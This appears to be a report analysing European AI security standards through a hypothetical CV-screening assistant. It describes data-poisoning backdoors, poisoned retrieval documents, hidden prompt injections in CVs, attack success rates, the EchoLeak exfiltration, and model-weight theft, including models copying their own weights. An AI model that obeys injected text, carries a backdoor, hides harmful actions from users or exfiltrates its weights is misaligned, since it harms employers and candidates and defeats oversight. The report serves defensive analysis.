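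So a backdoor can trigger a harmful action and survive clean training. But the poison made up 0.1% of that text, or about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, using the less effective trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend a lot on the behaviour they want, so 250 should not be taken as a threshold below which a developer is safe or above which an attack is sure to succeed.

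The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors grew stronger with size, while Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that planted opinions grew weaker. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. A preference between companies may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger.

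Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text planted in public web comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for quality and language. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which would be much less work for a program than for a person. The estimate uses one public set of filters, and a laboratory's own filters may catch more or less.

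### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data did little to stop the backdoors in the 250-document study, and in some cases it can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

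Lists of numbers can surprisingly pass on a language, though earlier research had already found that a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by another copy of itself. The new finding is the effect of the clean lists. Every poisoned example contained both a number task and the name Michael, so the training could link German to either. Without the clean lists, it apparently linked German to number tasks, which had no visible effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists had number tasks without German, so only the name could explain the German.

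The researchers put this into a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding closely matching clean data (q = 1) raises L to 37% at 1,000 clean examples, 63% at 5,000 and 76% at 100,000. With only 100 poisoned examples, L never exceeds about 6%, regardless of the amount of clean data.

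The formula fits the shape of the results, but it cannot explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works alone, as it did with another model. Beyond number lists, Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with old-fashioned bird names that made a model talk like someone from the 19th century, and in a small program that recognises handwritten digits. Apart from that program, they tested two small models, using poison they had made themselves. The clean data usually had to be of the same kind as the poison, and unrelated general instructions produced no German.

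A firm that fine-tunes a model on applications from several sources has that kind of clean data. If it tests the staffing agency's batch by fine-tuning a trial model on that batch alone, it might find nothing, then create the backdoor when it adds its other applications. Testing the final mixture would be safer, but the test would still have to include the trigger. Removing marks that identify the source, such as the agency's name or its template, might also help, but Clarke and colleagues have not tested this. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) likewise showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

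### What the provisions would do

A requirement can stop an attack, reveal it, limit the harm or help someone trace it afterwards. These are the provisions of EN 304 223 that bear most directly on poisoning:

| Provision | Verb | Effect on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | Shall | Stops crude poison; can miss examples that look ordinary |
| Re-run evaluations on released models (5.2.3-3) | Shall | Reveals general damage; misses a backdoor unless a test contains the trigger |
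| Publish hashes of model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Shall | Reveals a file that someone swapped after publication |
| Grant only the permissions a system needs (5.1.2-6) | Shall | Limits the harm, even if nobody finds the poison |
| Document the origin and use of public training data (5.2.4-2) | Shall | Helps trace poison afterwards |
| Record the source and the date of collection (5.2.4-2.1) | Should | Makes tracing precise |
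| Analyse logs for unexpected behaviour (5.4.2-2) | Should | May reveal a backdoor once someone uses it |
| Make sure a known good state can be restored (5.2.1-3.1) | Should | Helps recovery, if an unpoisoned version exists |

The provision on checking data is the only one in the table that aims to keep poisoned data out, and a firm can apply it only to data it can access. The software firm can check past applications but not the laboratory's training text. The other mandatory checks would miss a well-made backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so a firm that re-ran those tests would have seen no sign of the poisoning.

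ETSI justifies the duty to document public training data (provision 5.2.4-2) by warning that the discovery of poisoned data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection.

Recording the date on which a web page was collected is optional, though it is hard to see why. A program that collects web pages can easily store the address and time of each one, and without the time a developer can't tell a clean copy of a page from a poisoned copy. If a researcher reports that someone altered a group of web pages for one week in May, a laboratory with addresses and dates can find out whether it collected the altered versions. A laboratory that recorded only the name of a large public collection may be unable to find out, even though it has arguably met the mandatory provision.

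Developers could also use the same records before training to help keep poisoned data out. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added comments. ETSI asks for the records only so that developers can review the data afterwards.

The mandatory provision, 5.2.4-2, also covers only public data. The agency's invented applications reached the firm privately, so the firm does not have to document their origin. This is the standard's main provision on poisoning, but it has almost no effect on the firm, which fine-tunes on private records and trains on nothing from the public web. The standard separately recommends that developers document the sources of fine-tuning data.

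Tracing the poison does not remove it from the weights. In the 250-document study, further clean training slowly weakened one kind of backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived three stages of clean training. Restoring an earlier version works if the poison arrived during fine-tuning, because the firm can fine-tune the laboratory's original model again without the agency's applications. If the poison was in the laboratory's own training text, the firm may have no clean version to restore.

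The draft prEN 18282 goes further than EN 304 223, at least in outline. It has separate clauses for data poisoning (10.1) and model poisoning (10.2), and arranges the measures in each under "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". It also has a clause on testing a system's resistance to poisoning (11.4), which EN 304 223 lacks.

Three of the five kinds of measure depend on somebody noticing the attack. CEN-CENELEC defines detection as identifying an actual or attempted attack, during training or in use, for example by analysing data or watching how the system behaves. A firm can respond to or resolve poisoning only after detecting it. A firm that analyses each batch of data separately may miss the effect that Clarke and colleagues found, and one that watches behaviour may see nothing until the trigger appears. Tests for resistance have the same difficulty, because a tester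 who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it.

"Control" is therefore more useful than its position at the end of the list suggests. In the draft it means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack, and such measures can run all the time, even when no one suspects poisoning. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend restricting what agents can do, and screening their commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. This works well against an assistant that suddenly tries to delete the applicant database. It does less against the staffing agency's poison, which only changes scores, because the assistant is supposed to write scores. To deal with that, the firm would need something like a regular comparison of the assistant's rankings with those of recruiters who have not seen the assistant's.

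### A poisoned document in a search index

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer and add what they find to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the firm gives its assistant an index of the employer's hiring rules and descriptions of professional qualifications. The agency plants a document there that falsely describes its two-week course as equivalent to a professional licence. The assistant retrieves the document, relies on it and scores the agency's candidates higher, although the model's weights have not changed.

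Such attacks require access only to the document collection, not to training, as *TRIS* (2026) points out. In earlier work, five poisoned documents per question were enough to succeed more than 90% of the time. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), a poisoned document works only if the search returns it and the model adopts its claim. If each happened 80% of the time, the attack would work about 64% of the time. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that filters that look only at the text are a weak defence, because the attacker writes the text and can make it relevant, fluent and plausible.

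Under ETSI's definition, this is not data poisoning, because the document is not in a training dataset. It is data poisoning under CEN-CENELEC's draft definition, which covers training data and also "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference is the stage when the model is in use.

If the document also told the assistant to rank the agency's candidates first, planting it would count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under the draft. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that a system later processes, including retrieved information. The two definitions overlap whenever a planted document contains an instruction, but it is not always clear whether one does. For example, "Employers must treat this course as a licence" is a false claim about the rules, but a model may well interpret it as an order.

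Taken literally, the draft's definition would also count a new CV with hidden white text as data poisoning, because the CV is data used during inference. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they define prompt injection separately.

The label affects what a firm has to do, so a firm might be tempted to choose the one that requires less work. Under EN 304 223, the duty to document origins applies to public training data, so nobody has to record who added a document to the index or when. The duty to check "data and inputs" and the limit on permissions do apply. Under the draft, a firm that classes the attack as data poisoning would look to clause 10.1, which lists five kinds of measure, and to the tests for poisoning. If it classed the attack only as prompt injection, it would probably look to a short clause on generative AI that lists no separate kinds of measure.

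The drawback of the broader definition is that it covers problems with different remedies. A firm that finds poison in its training data may have to retrain the model, but it can delete a poisoned document from an index in seconds, and the assistant will stop retrieving it. Until then, the document can affect one search after another, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. The firm therefore also has to find the rankings that the document has already influenced, which requires a log of the documents the assistant retrieved for each candidate.

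Even so, the draft is right to include the index. If the definition covered only training data, the false course description would be neither data poisoning nor prompt injection, since it contains no instruction, and a firm that checked for threats by name could miss it. CEN-CENELEC could avoid most of the confusion by naming tampering with training data and with retrieved data as separate kinds of poisoning, and by stating that a document containing instructions also needs the measures for prompt injection. The employer would then know that it has to control who can add documents to the index, which neither the software firm nor the laboratory can do for it.

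## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker uses instructions to make an AI system behave against its intended use. For example, a CV might contain a sentence hidden in white text that tells an AI screening assistant to approve the CV for interview.

The white lettering only hides the sentence from the recruiter. The model could follow a sentence in black just as easily.

### Direct and indirect injection

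CEN-CENELEC defines two forms of prompt injection in prEN 18282. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the system input that contains instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as a document or a web page. A recruiter who words a request to make an AI assistant reveal the firm's secret scoring rules is attempting a direct injection. A job candidate who hides an instruction in white text in a document is attempting an indirect one, because the recruiter is the user and the instruction reaches the assistant through the document.

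A prompt injection in a CV is harder to classify when the candidate uploads the CV to a website that scores it at once, because the candidate is then arguably the one interacting with the system. CEN-CENELEC's notes still suggest that the injection is indirect, because they list documents as a typical source of indirect injection. If the website also had a chat window for screening questions, an instruction typed there would be a direct injection.

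*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) does not distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection. The difference matters when an employer has to respond to an attack. The employer can close the attacker's account after a direct injection, but after an indirect one the user, such as a recruiter, is a victim, and closing their account would achieve nothing.

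Both definitions depend on the attacker's purpose, which software cannot observe. A cover letter that ends "Please invite me to an interview" contains an instruction, but an ordinary, polite one. A filter that removed every such sentence would damage honest applications, while allowing them all would let through attacks worded as polite requests.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that leads to very different and unwanted behaviour. Its example is a noise pattern that misleads an image recognition system. Prompt injection differs because the injected sentence is a command, and it works because the model has learned to follow instructions.

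Suppose a candidate hides in their CV a list of every skill mentioned in the job advertisement. The list contains no instruction, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a prompt injection. A hidden instruction can be both, because one sentence is a small change to a two-page CV and may have a large effect on the score. The draft also defines a broader term, "model evasion", which includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

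A jailbreak gets a model to break the rules its laboratory trained into it, for example by writing malicious code. A prompt injection need not break any of those rules, because the attacker is overriding the software firm's instructions rather than the laboratory's. Ranking a candidate first is acceptable behaviour for a model, so the laboratory's safety training does not lead it to refuse.

CEN-CENELEC's definition of direct prompt injection covers most jailbreaks, since a user attempting one also supplies crafted instructions against the system's intended use. It still helps to separate jailbreaks from other prompt injections in a risk analysis. The laboratory can train its model to refuse requests for malicious code, but only the software firm and the employer can decide what actions a stranger's CV can trigger.

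### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL commands into an input such as the name field of a web form, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this, but programmers have no equivalent for a language model.

David C worries that security staff who know SQL injection will look for the equivalent fix anyway, and may buy a product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Filters that block known phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Developers can also train a model to prioritise instructions over data, or mark which parts of its input are data. These methods make attacks harder but do not rule them out.

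David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone gets a program to use privileges that the attacker lacks. For example, a job candidate cannot read the employer's applicant database, but the employer's AI assistant can. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but a language model remains confusable. They should therefore assume that an attacker who controls text the model reads can use every tool the model can, and design the system to limit the harm. If the remaining risk is too high, David C adds, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

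SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of data leaks led to better defaults. Firms are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and David C expects a similar wave of breaches unless they design for prompt injection.

David C says only that a fix for prompt injection "may never" arrive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model. Nobody has proved this. The argument concerns models that mix instructions and data in one stream, so it would not apply to a future design that kept them apart.

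### What the two texts require

ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the introduction to EN 304 223 as one of the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. None of the 72 provisions mentions it, and the standard does not mention direct prompt injection at all. Firms therefore have to rely on general provisions.

The broadest provision is 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. A CV containing an injected instruction clearly fits this definition.

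Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs, which by ETSI's definition includes removing malicious content. The software firm could compare the text it extracts from each PDF with the visible page and discard anything hidden. That would stop white text but not an instruction in small, visible print. Oddly, ETSI requires the checks "when designing the model" and again when developers revise it, but the CVs arrive later. A firm might argue that it only has to check the data it used to build the assistant. Since the provision mentions inputs as well as data, the better reading is that the firm has to design checks that run on every CV.

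Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. Telling the model in its prompt never to delete an applicant does not change those permissions, so the firm's assistant could still delete one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a prompt is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The paper recommends leaving the forbidden function out of the interface so that the model cannot call it.

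System operators must also log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), though analysing the logs is only a recommendation. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts before an injection works, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. This may not help the employer much, because a candidate can practise on a similar model elsewhere and submit only the version that worked.

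One recommendation nearly covers direct injection. Developers *should* evaluate a model's outputs to make sure they do not give system operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system" (5.2.5-4.1). It does not cover candidates, who have the strongest motive to attempt injection but are neither operators nor end-users.

CEN-CENELEC defines both forms of prompt injection in prEN 18282 but gives little space to dealing with them. Clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", begins on page 35 of the draft, and the next clause begins on page 36. Clause 10.6 has no subclauses, while the clause on data poisoning has five. The list of attacks in the draft's scope does not include prompt injection.

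The scope includes inputs "designed to cause the model to make a mistake", and a hidden instruction is such an input. The software firm would therefore be wise to apply clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks and model evasion, as well as 10.6. Clause 10.3 has separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, and clause 11.5 adds adversarial testing. Clause 10.3 is an imperfect fit, because a defence against noise in an image may not work against an instruction written in English. CEN-CENELEC could still expand clause 10.6 before it publishes the final standard, and prompt injection seems important enough for the same five headings as poisoning.

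### The argument that nobody can comply

ETSI's requirement to withstand attacks is open to an objection:

1. Developers and operators *shall* ensure that their AI systems withstand adversarial attacks.
2. Prompt injection is an adversarial attack.
3. A system withstands an attack only if it reliably keeps working as intended when someone tries it.
4. No known defence makes a language model reliably ignore injected instructions.
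5. A system built on a language model cannot resist an injection that its model follows.

If all five are true, no system that uses a language model to read strangers' text can meet the requirement. In that case, either every firm that claims such a system conforms is wrong, or "withstand" requires less than it seems to.

ETSI is unlikely to have intended a baseline that no generative AI system could meet, because the standard's scope expressly includes generative AI.

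The first two premises come straight from ETSI's text. The fourth depends on evidence, and the tests of 2026 support it.

### How often attacks succeed

The largest set of results comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI laboratories and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file, that an AI agent read while doing a task for someone else. In 32 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user hid this.

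Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants had not begun to run out of working attacks.

Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attack is likely to succeed if there are enough attempts. If 200 candidates each sent the employer one CV containing an injected prompt, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

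Real candidates would probably do worse than that, because the participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attacks, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. But they did not test attackers who adapt over several turns of a conversation, who might be more effective.

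These models are no longer the newest. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and AI developers are co-sponsoring a public contest to attack agents in the form customers use.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports higher figures. On average across models from several families, without added defences, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to a stricter automatic check. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models, tasks and attacks differ and *INFUSE* did not rely on volunteer attackers.

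*INFUSE* also measured how well the models did their assigned tasks. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, as judged by the language model. An injection can therefore do damage even when the attacker fails. For example, the assistant might refuse to send mail to a stranger but still score the rest of the CVs badly.

### Residual risk

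One reply is to reject the third premise. Both texts allow for some remaining risk, so "withstand" cannot mean "never fail". Locks and fire doors are rated for how long they hold, and people still say that they withstand burglars and fire.

ETSI's text only modestly supports this reply. The warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems appears in a recommendation about monitoring, and ETSI does not connect it to the requirement to withstand attacks. Residual risk also does not show that a firm has met its requirements, though it is normally what is left after the firm has met them.

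CEN-CENELEC's draft deals with the problem better. It opens with principles for interpreting the rest of the document, one of which is that the document does not guarantee protection against every attack. Another allows a provider that cannot reasonably implement a particular technique to use a different measure, provided it justifies this in its technical documentation. If the software firm argued that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection, it would still have to document what it did instead.

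Reading "withstand" to allow residual risk makes compliance possible, but it sets no minimum level of resistance. A firm whose assistant follows half of the injected instructions could also call its failures residual risk. Anyone who accepts this reading therefore needs acceptance criteria for testing, because without them any level of resistance a firm achieves would meet the requirement.

### Designs that limit the damage

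The other reply rejects the fifth premise, and I think it is the stronger one.

ETSI's requirement applies to AI systems, but the evidence concerns models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a system can remain secure even if an attacker can fool its model. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

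| Pattern | In the screening assistant | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a recruiter's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing through a CV, but the model cannot score CVs either |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it opens any CV | Change the content of a step, such as the wording of a summary email |
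| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each CV and returns only a number, and ordinary code sorts the numbers | Raise the score of the attacker's own CV |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never reads a CV; another reads CVs but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes CVs to a model without tools | Falsify the values that the program handles |
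| Context minimisation | The system turns a candidate's chat question into a database query, then deletes the question before answering | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

One of the paper's ten case studies is a résumé-screening assistant, which it matches with the map-reduce and dual LLM patterns. All six patterns make an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees, so a firm has to decide in advance which tasks its assistant will do.

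The best-known implementation is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to score the CVs for a post and email the results to the head of department. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program with those steps. A second, quarantined model reads the CVs but cannot use tools or change the program. An instruction in a CV to email the applicant database to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step.

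*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that fixing a program's steps in advance does not protect the data that passes through them. If one step sends a document to an address found in a CV, an attacker who writes the CV can choose the address. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks the value against security policies before using a tool. A policy could block confidential documents from going to any unauthorised address, including one that the quarantined model extracted from a CV.

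Researchers disagree about how much this protection reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A firm whose assistant finished half as many tasks would be tempted to switch the checks off.

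The same paper offers an alternative, a small programming language in which every value carries a label showing its source. An agent written in it did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. A computer has checked the proofs of the language's security properties. These proofs are stronger evidence than the test result, because attackers adapt to fixed tests, and Dziemian and colleagues note that new attacks have broken defences that once reported no successful attacks. But the banking results may not carry over to scoring a CV, which is a matter of judgement, because banking tasks have clear right answers and clear limits on who may receive money.

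### EchoLeak

Prompt injection has also worked against a product in wide use. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

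ETSI's provision on permissions might not have prevented this. An office assistant needs to read email and internal files, and may need to fetch material from the web. A firm that assessed these permissions one at a time could approve all three, because each is necessary for the assistant's function, but the danger came from combining them. The screening assistant would have the same kind of combination if it could read strangers' CVs, search the applicant database and send mail.

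*EchoLeak* recommends grouping sources by how much the organisation trusts them, and answering from only one level of trust at a time. If Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, the attack would fail. The paper also recommends that the assistant ask the user before contacting an outside address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so a firm should ask for approval only for the few actions that matter.

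David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. ETSI could turn this into a provision by requiring firms to assess permissions in combination and to assume that whoever wrote the text controls the model. An assessor could check compliance without measuring how often injections succeed. The firm would list everything that a stranger's CV, for example, could cause in the worst case, and the assessor would look for a control outside the model that prevents each unacceptable outcome.

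### The score itself

Under this rule, a CV-screening model whose privileges dropped to the candidate's could not write a score at all, because candidates have no right to set their own scores. A screening system legitimately holds permission to write scores, and Nannini and colleagues cite a survey which found that current defences do not stop attackers from misusing such permissions.

Map-reduce limits the harm from a prompt injection in a CV. The injection can raise that CV's score but cannot lower anyone else's or access the database. A candidate could achieve much the same by inventing a degree, a risk employers already manage by having a person read the CV and check its claims.

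The same check works here if recruiters read the shortlisted CVs instead of relying on the assistant's summary. A candidate with little relevant experience and a nearly perfect score should stand out. When the recruiter removes that candidate, the employer also has to move the next one onto the shortlist. Otherwise, the person in eleventh place still misses an interview because of the attack, even though it was caught.

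This works less well if the assistant rejects candidates automatically, or if the attacker is a plausible candidate who needed only a slightly higher score. An employer that cannot accept those errors has to stop using the language model for scoring. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) similarly concludes that language models used to build security systems should be surrounded by other systems or, in some situations, not used. The firm could still use the model to extract dates and qualifications from each CV, and calculate the score with ordinary code. A candidate could then falsify a date, but a recruiter can check the extracted date against the visible page.

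## Theft of models, and their disposal at end of life

A confidentiality attack extracts training data, weights or hidden instructions from an AI system. The system usually keeps working, so its owner may never notice the theft.

Suppose a rival wants to copy the software firm's CV-screening assistant. It could bribe an engineer at the AI laboratory to copy the fine-tuned weights from a server. It could also open a customer account, submit thousands of CVs and train its own model on the scores, a method called distillation. With the same account, it could try to make the assistant repeat details of past applicants from its fine-tuning data, or reveal the firm's scoring instructions.

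CEN-CENELEC's definition of a confidentiality attack in prEN 18282 is broad enough to cover all four thefts. But a note to the definition adds that such attacks exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces, and the bribed engineer uses none of these. The note fits the rest of the draft, which leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and copying a file from a server is a conventional theft. A firm that relied on the draft alone might protect its assistant's answers but leave the weights on an unencrypted disk.

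### Provisions against each kind of theft

EN 304 223 deals with stolen files as well as with attacks through an interface.

| Target | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | Proportionate protections for confidential weights (5.2.1-4.2); appropriate access controls (5.2.2-1) | None specific |
| A copy made through the interface | Controls on attacks through an API, such as rate limits (5.2.2-2) | Check that outputs do not allow reverse engineering (5.2.5-4) |
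| Training data in outputs | Match the system's use to the sensitivity of its training data (5.1.2-5) | The same check on outputs |
| Hidden instructions | Secure AI assets in general (5.2.1-2) | The same check, if the instructions count as part of the model |

An API is a connection through which one program uses another. Limiting how often each customer can use it slows down a rival trying to copy the model, but the limit is hard to set. If the rival needs scores for 100,000 CVs and the firm allows each account 1,000 a day, the copying takes 100 days, or ten days with ten accounts. A large employer may need just as many scores in one hiring round, so a limit low enough to stop the rival could also block a legitimate customer.

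ETSI's rule about keeping private training data in separate environments protects the files. But a model can memorise parts of that data, and its weights leave the development environment when the assistant goes into service. Provision 5.2.5-4 addresses this leak directly, but it is only a recommendation and, like the recommendation on unintended influence, does not cover candidates.

Hidden instructions have the least protection. Provision 5.2.5-4 concerns "non-public aspects of the model", but ETSI defines a system prompt as an input to the model. A firm could therefore argue that the scoring rules in its prompt fall outside the provision. Either way, the firm would be wise to write its prompt assuming that candidates will eventually read it, and to keep passwords out of it.

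ETSI requires protections for the weights themselves to be "proportionate", but doesn't specify whether that means proportionate to the cost of training the model, the harm a thief could do with it or the firm's budget. This duty falls only on developers. If the employer ran the fine-tuned model on its own servers, it would hold a complete copy of the weights, but as a system operator it would have only the general duties to secure its assets and control access to them.

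### Security levels that name an attacker

Another way to write such a requirement is to name the attacker the protections must stop. RAND, an American research organisation, did this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defined five security levels after interviewing 32 experts from national security, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | A possible thief of the laboratory's weights |
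|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student trying out leaked passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A hacker who sends the same malicious email to hundreds of firms |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | The bribed engineer |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | An intelligence agency that runs many such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The same agency, with this theft among its main aims |

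RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of all a developer's spending on data, computing and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and can run the model for a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked.

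Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, the laboratory brings in outside security reviewers and monitors copies of the weights. At SL3, it has two independent layers of security and lets staff use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the laboratory stores the weights. This slows theft because the files are large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them.

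The levels depend on expert judgement. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then used a rough centre of their opinions rather than a calculated average. The experts agreed that feasibility was especially uncertain for attacks specific to AI, which include extracting or distilling a model through its API. The levels are therefore a better guide to theft from storage than to copying through an API.

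RAND also warns that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its own needs, and describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A five-person software firm that tried to reach SL4 would probably go bankrupt. But specifying the attacker lets an outsider test the protections. For example, an assessor can hire a tester to act as a bribed engineer and try to steal the weights. A requirement for "proportionate" protections can't be tested this way until someone has decided what they must withstand.

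Two publications have extended these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write security requirements for AI data centres at the top level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because an engineer can reveal some of it in a brief conversation, and limiting data transfer speeds would not prevent that.

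### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers model theft in its *Safety & Security Chapter*. This chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act regulates for "systemic risk", or the potential for harm on a very large scale. The chapter's chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. The chapter might cover the laboratory in the example, but not the software firm.

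Each signatory to the Code defines its own "Security Goal" instead of meeting a numbered security level. The goal names the attackers the signatory intends to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects given what its models can do. The first two groups roughly match SL3, but the Code doesn't specify how skilled the outsiders are, and the goal has to cover states only if the signatory expects them to attack. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on how they meet their goal, including how far their measures align with relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

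An appendix lists the measures, which come from several of RAND's levels. They include one method of checking devices on a network, from SL3, and confidential computing, from SL4, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. Signatories also keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights and limit how many people have access. The appendix includes models among the possible insiders, so signatories isolate them to make it harder for a model to copy its own weights out.

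The Code is less strict than RAND on outside checks. RAND requires external reviews from SL2 upwards, while the Code calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the laboratory initially decides for itself. A signatory can also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office.

The Code requires signatories to protect a model throughout its life, including during development before it reaches the market, so half-trained weights are covered too. Signatories can phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. The duty ends when the weights are available for public download or the signatory has securely deleted them. A signatory that retires a model but keeps the weights in an archive still has to protect them.

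A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent large-scale harm, because a criminal would have little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Oddly, though, if a thief published the weights of the world's best model, every weaker model would become exempt, including other laboratories' models.

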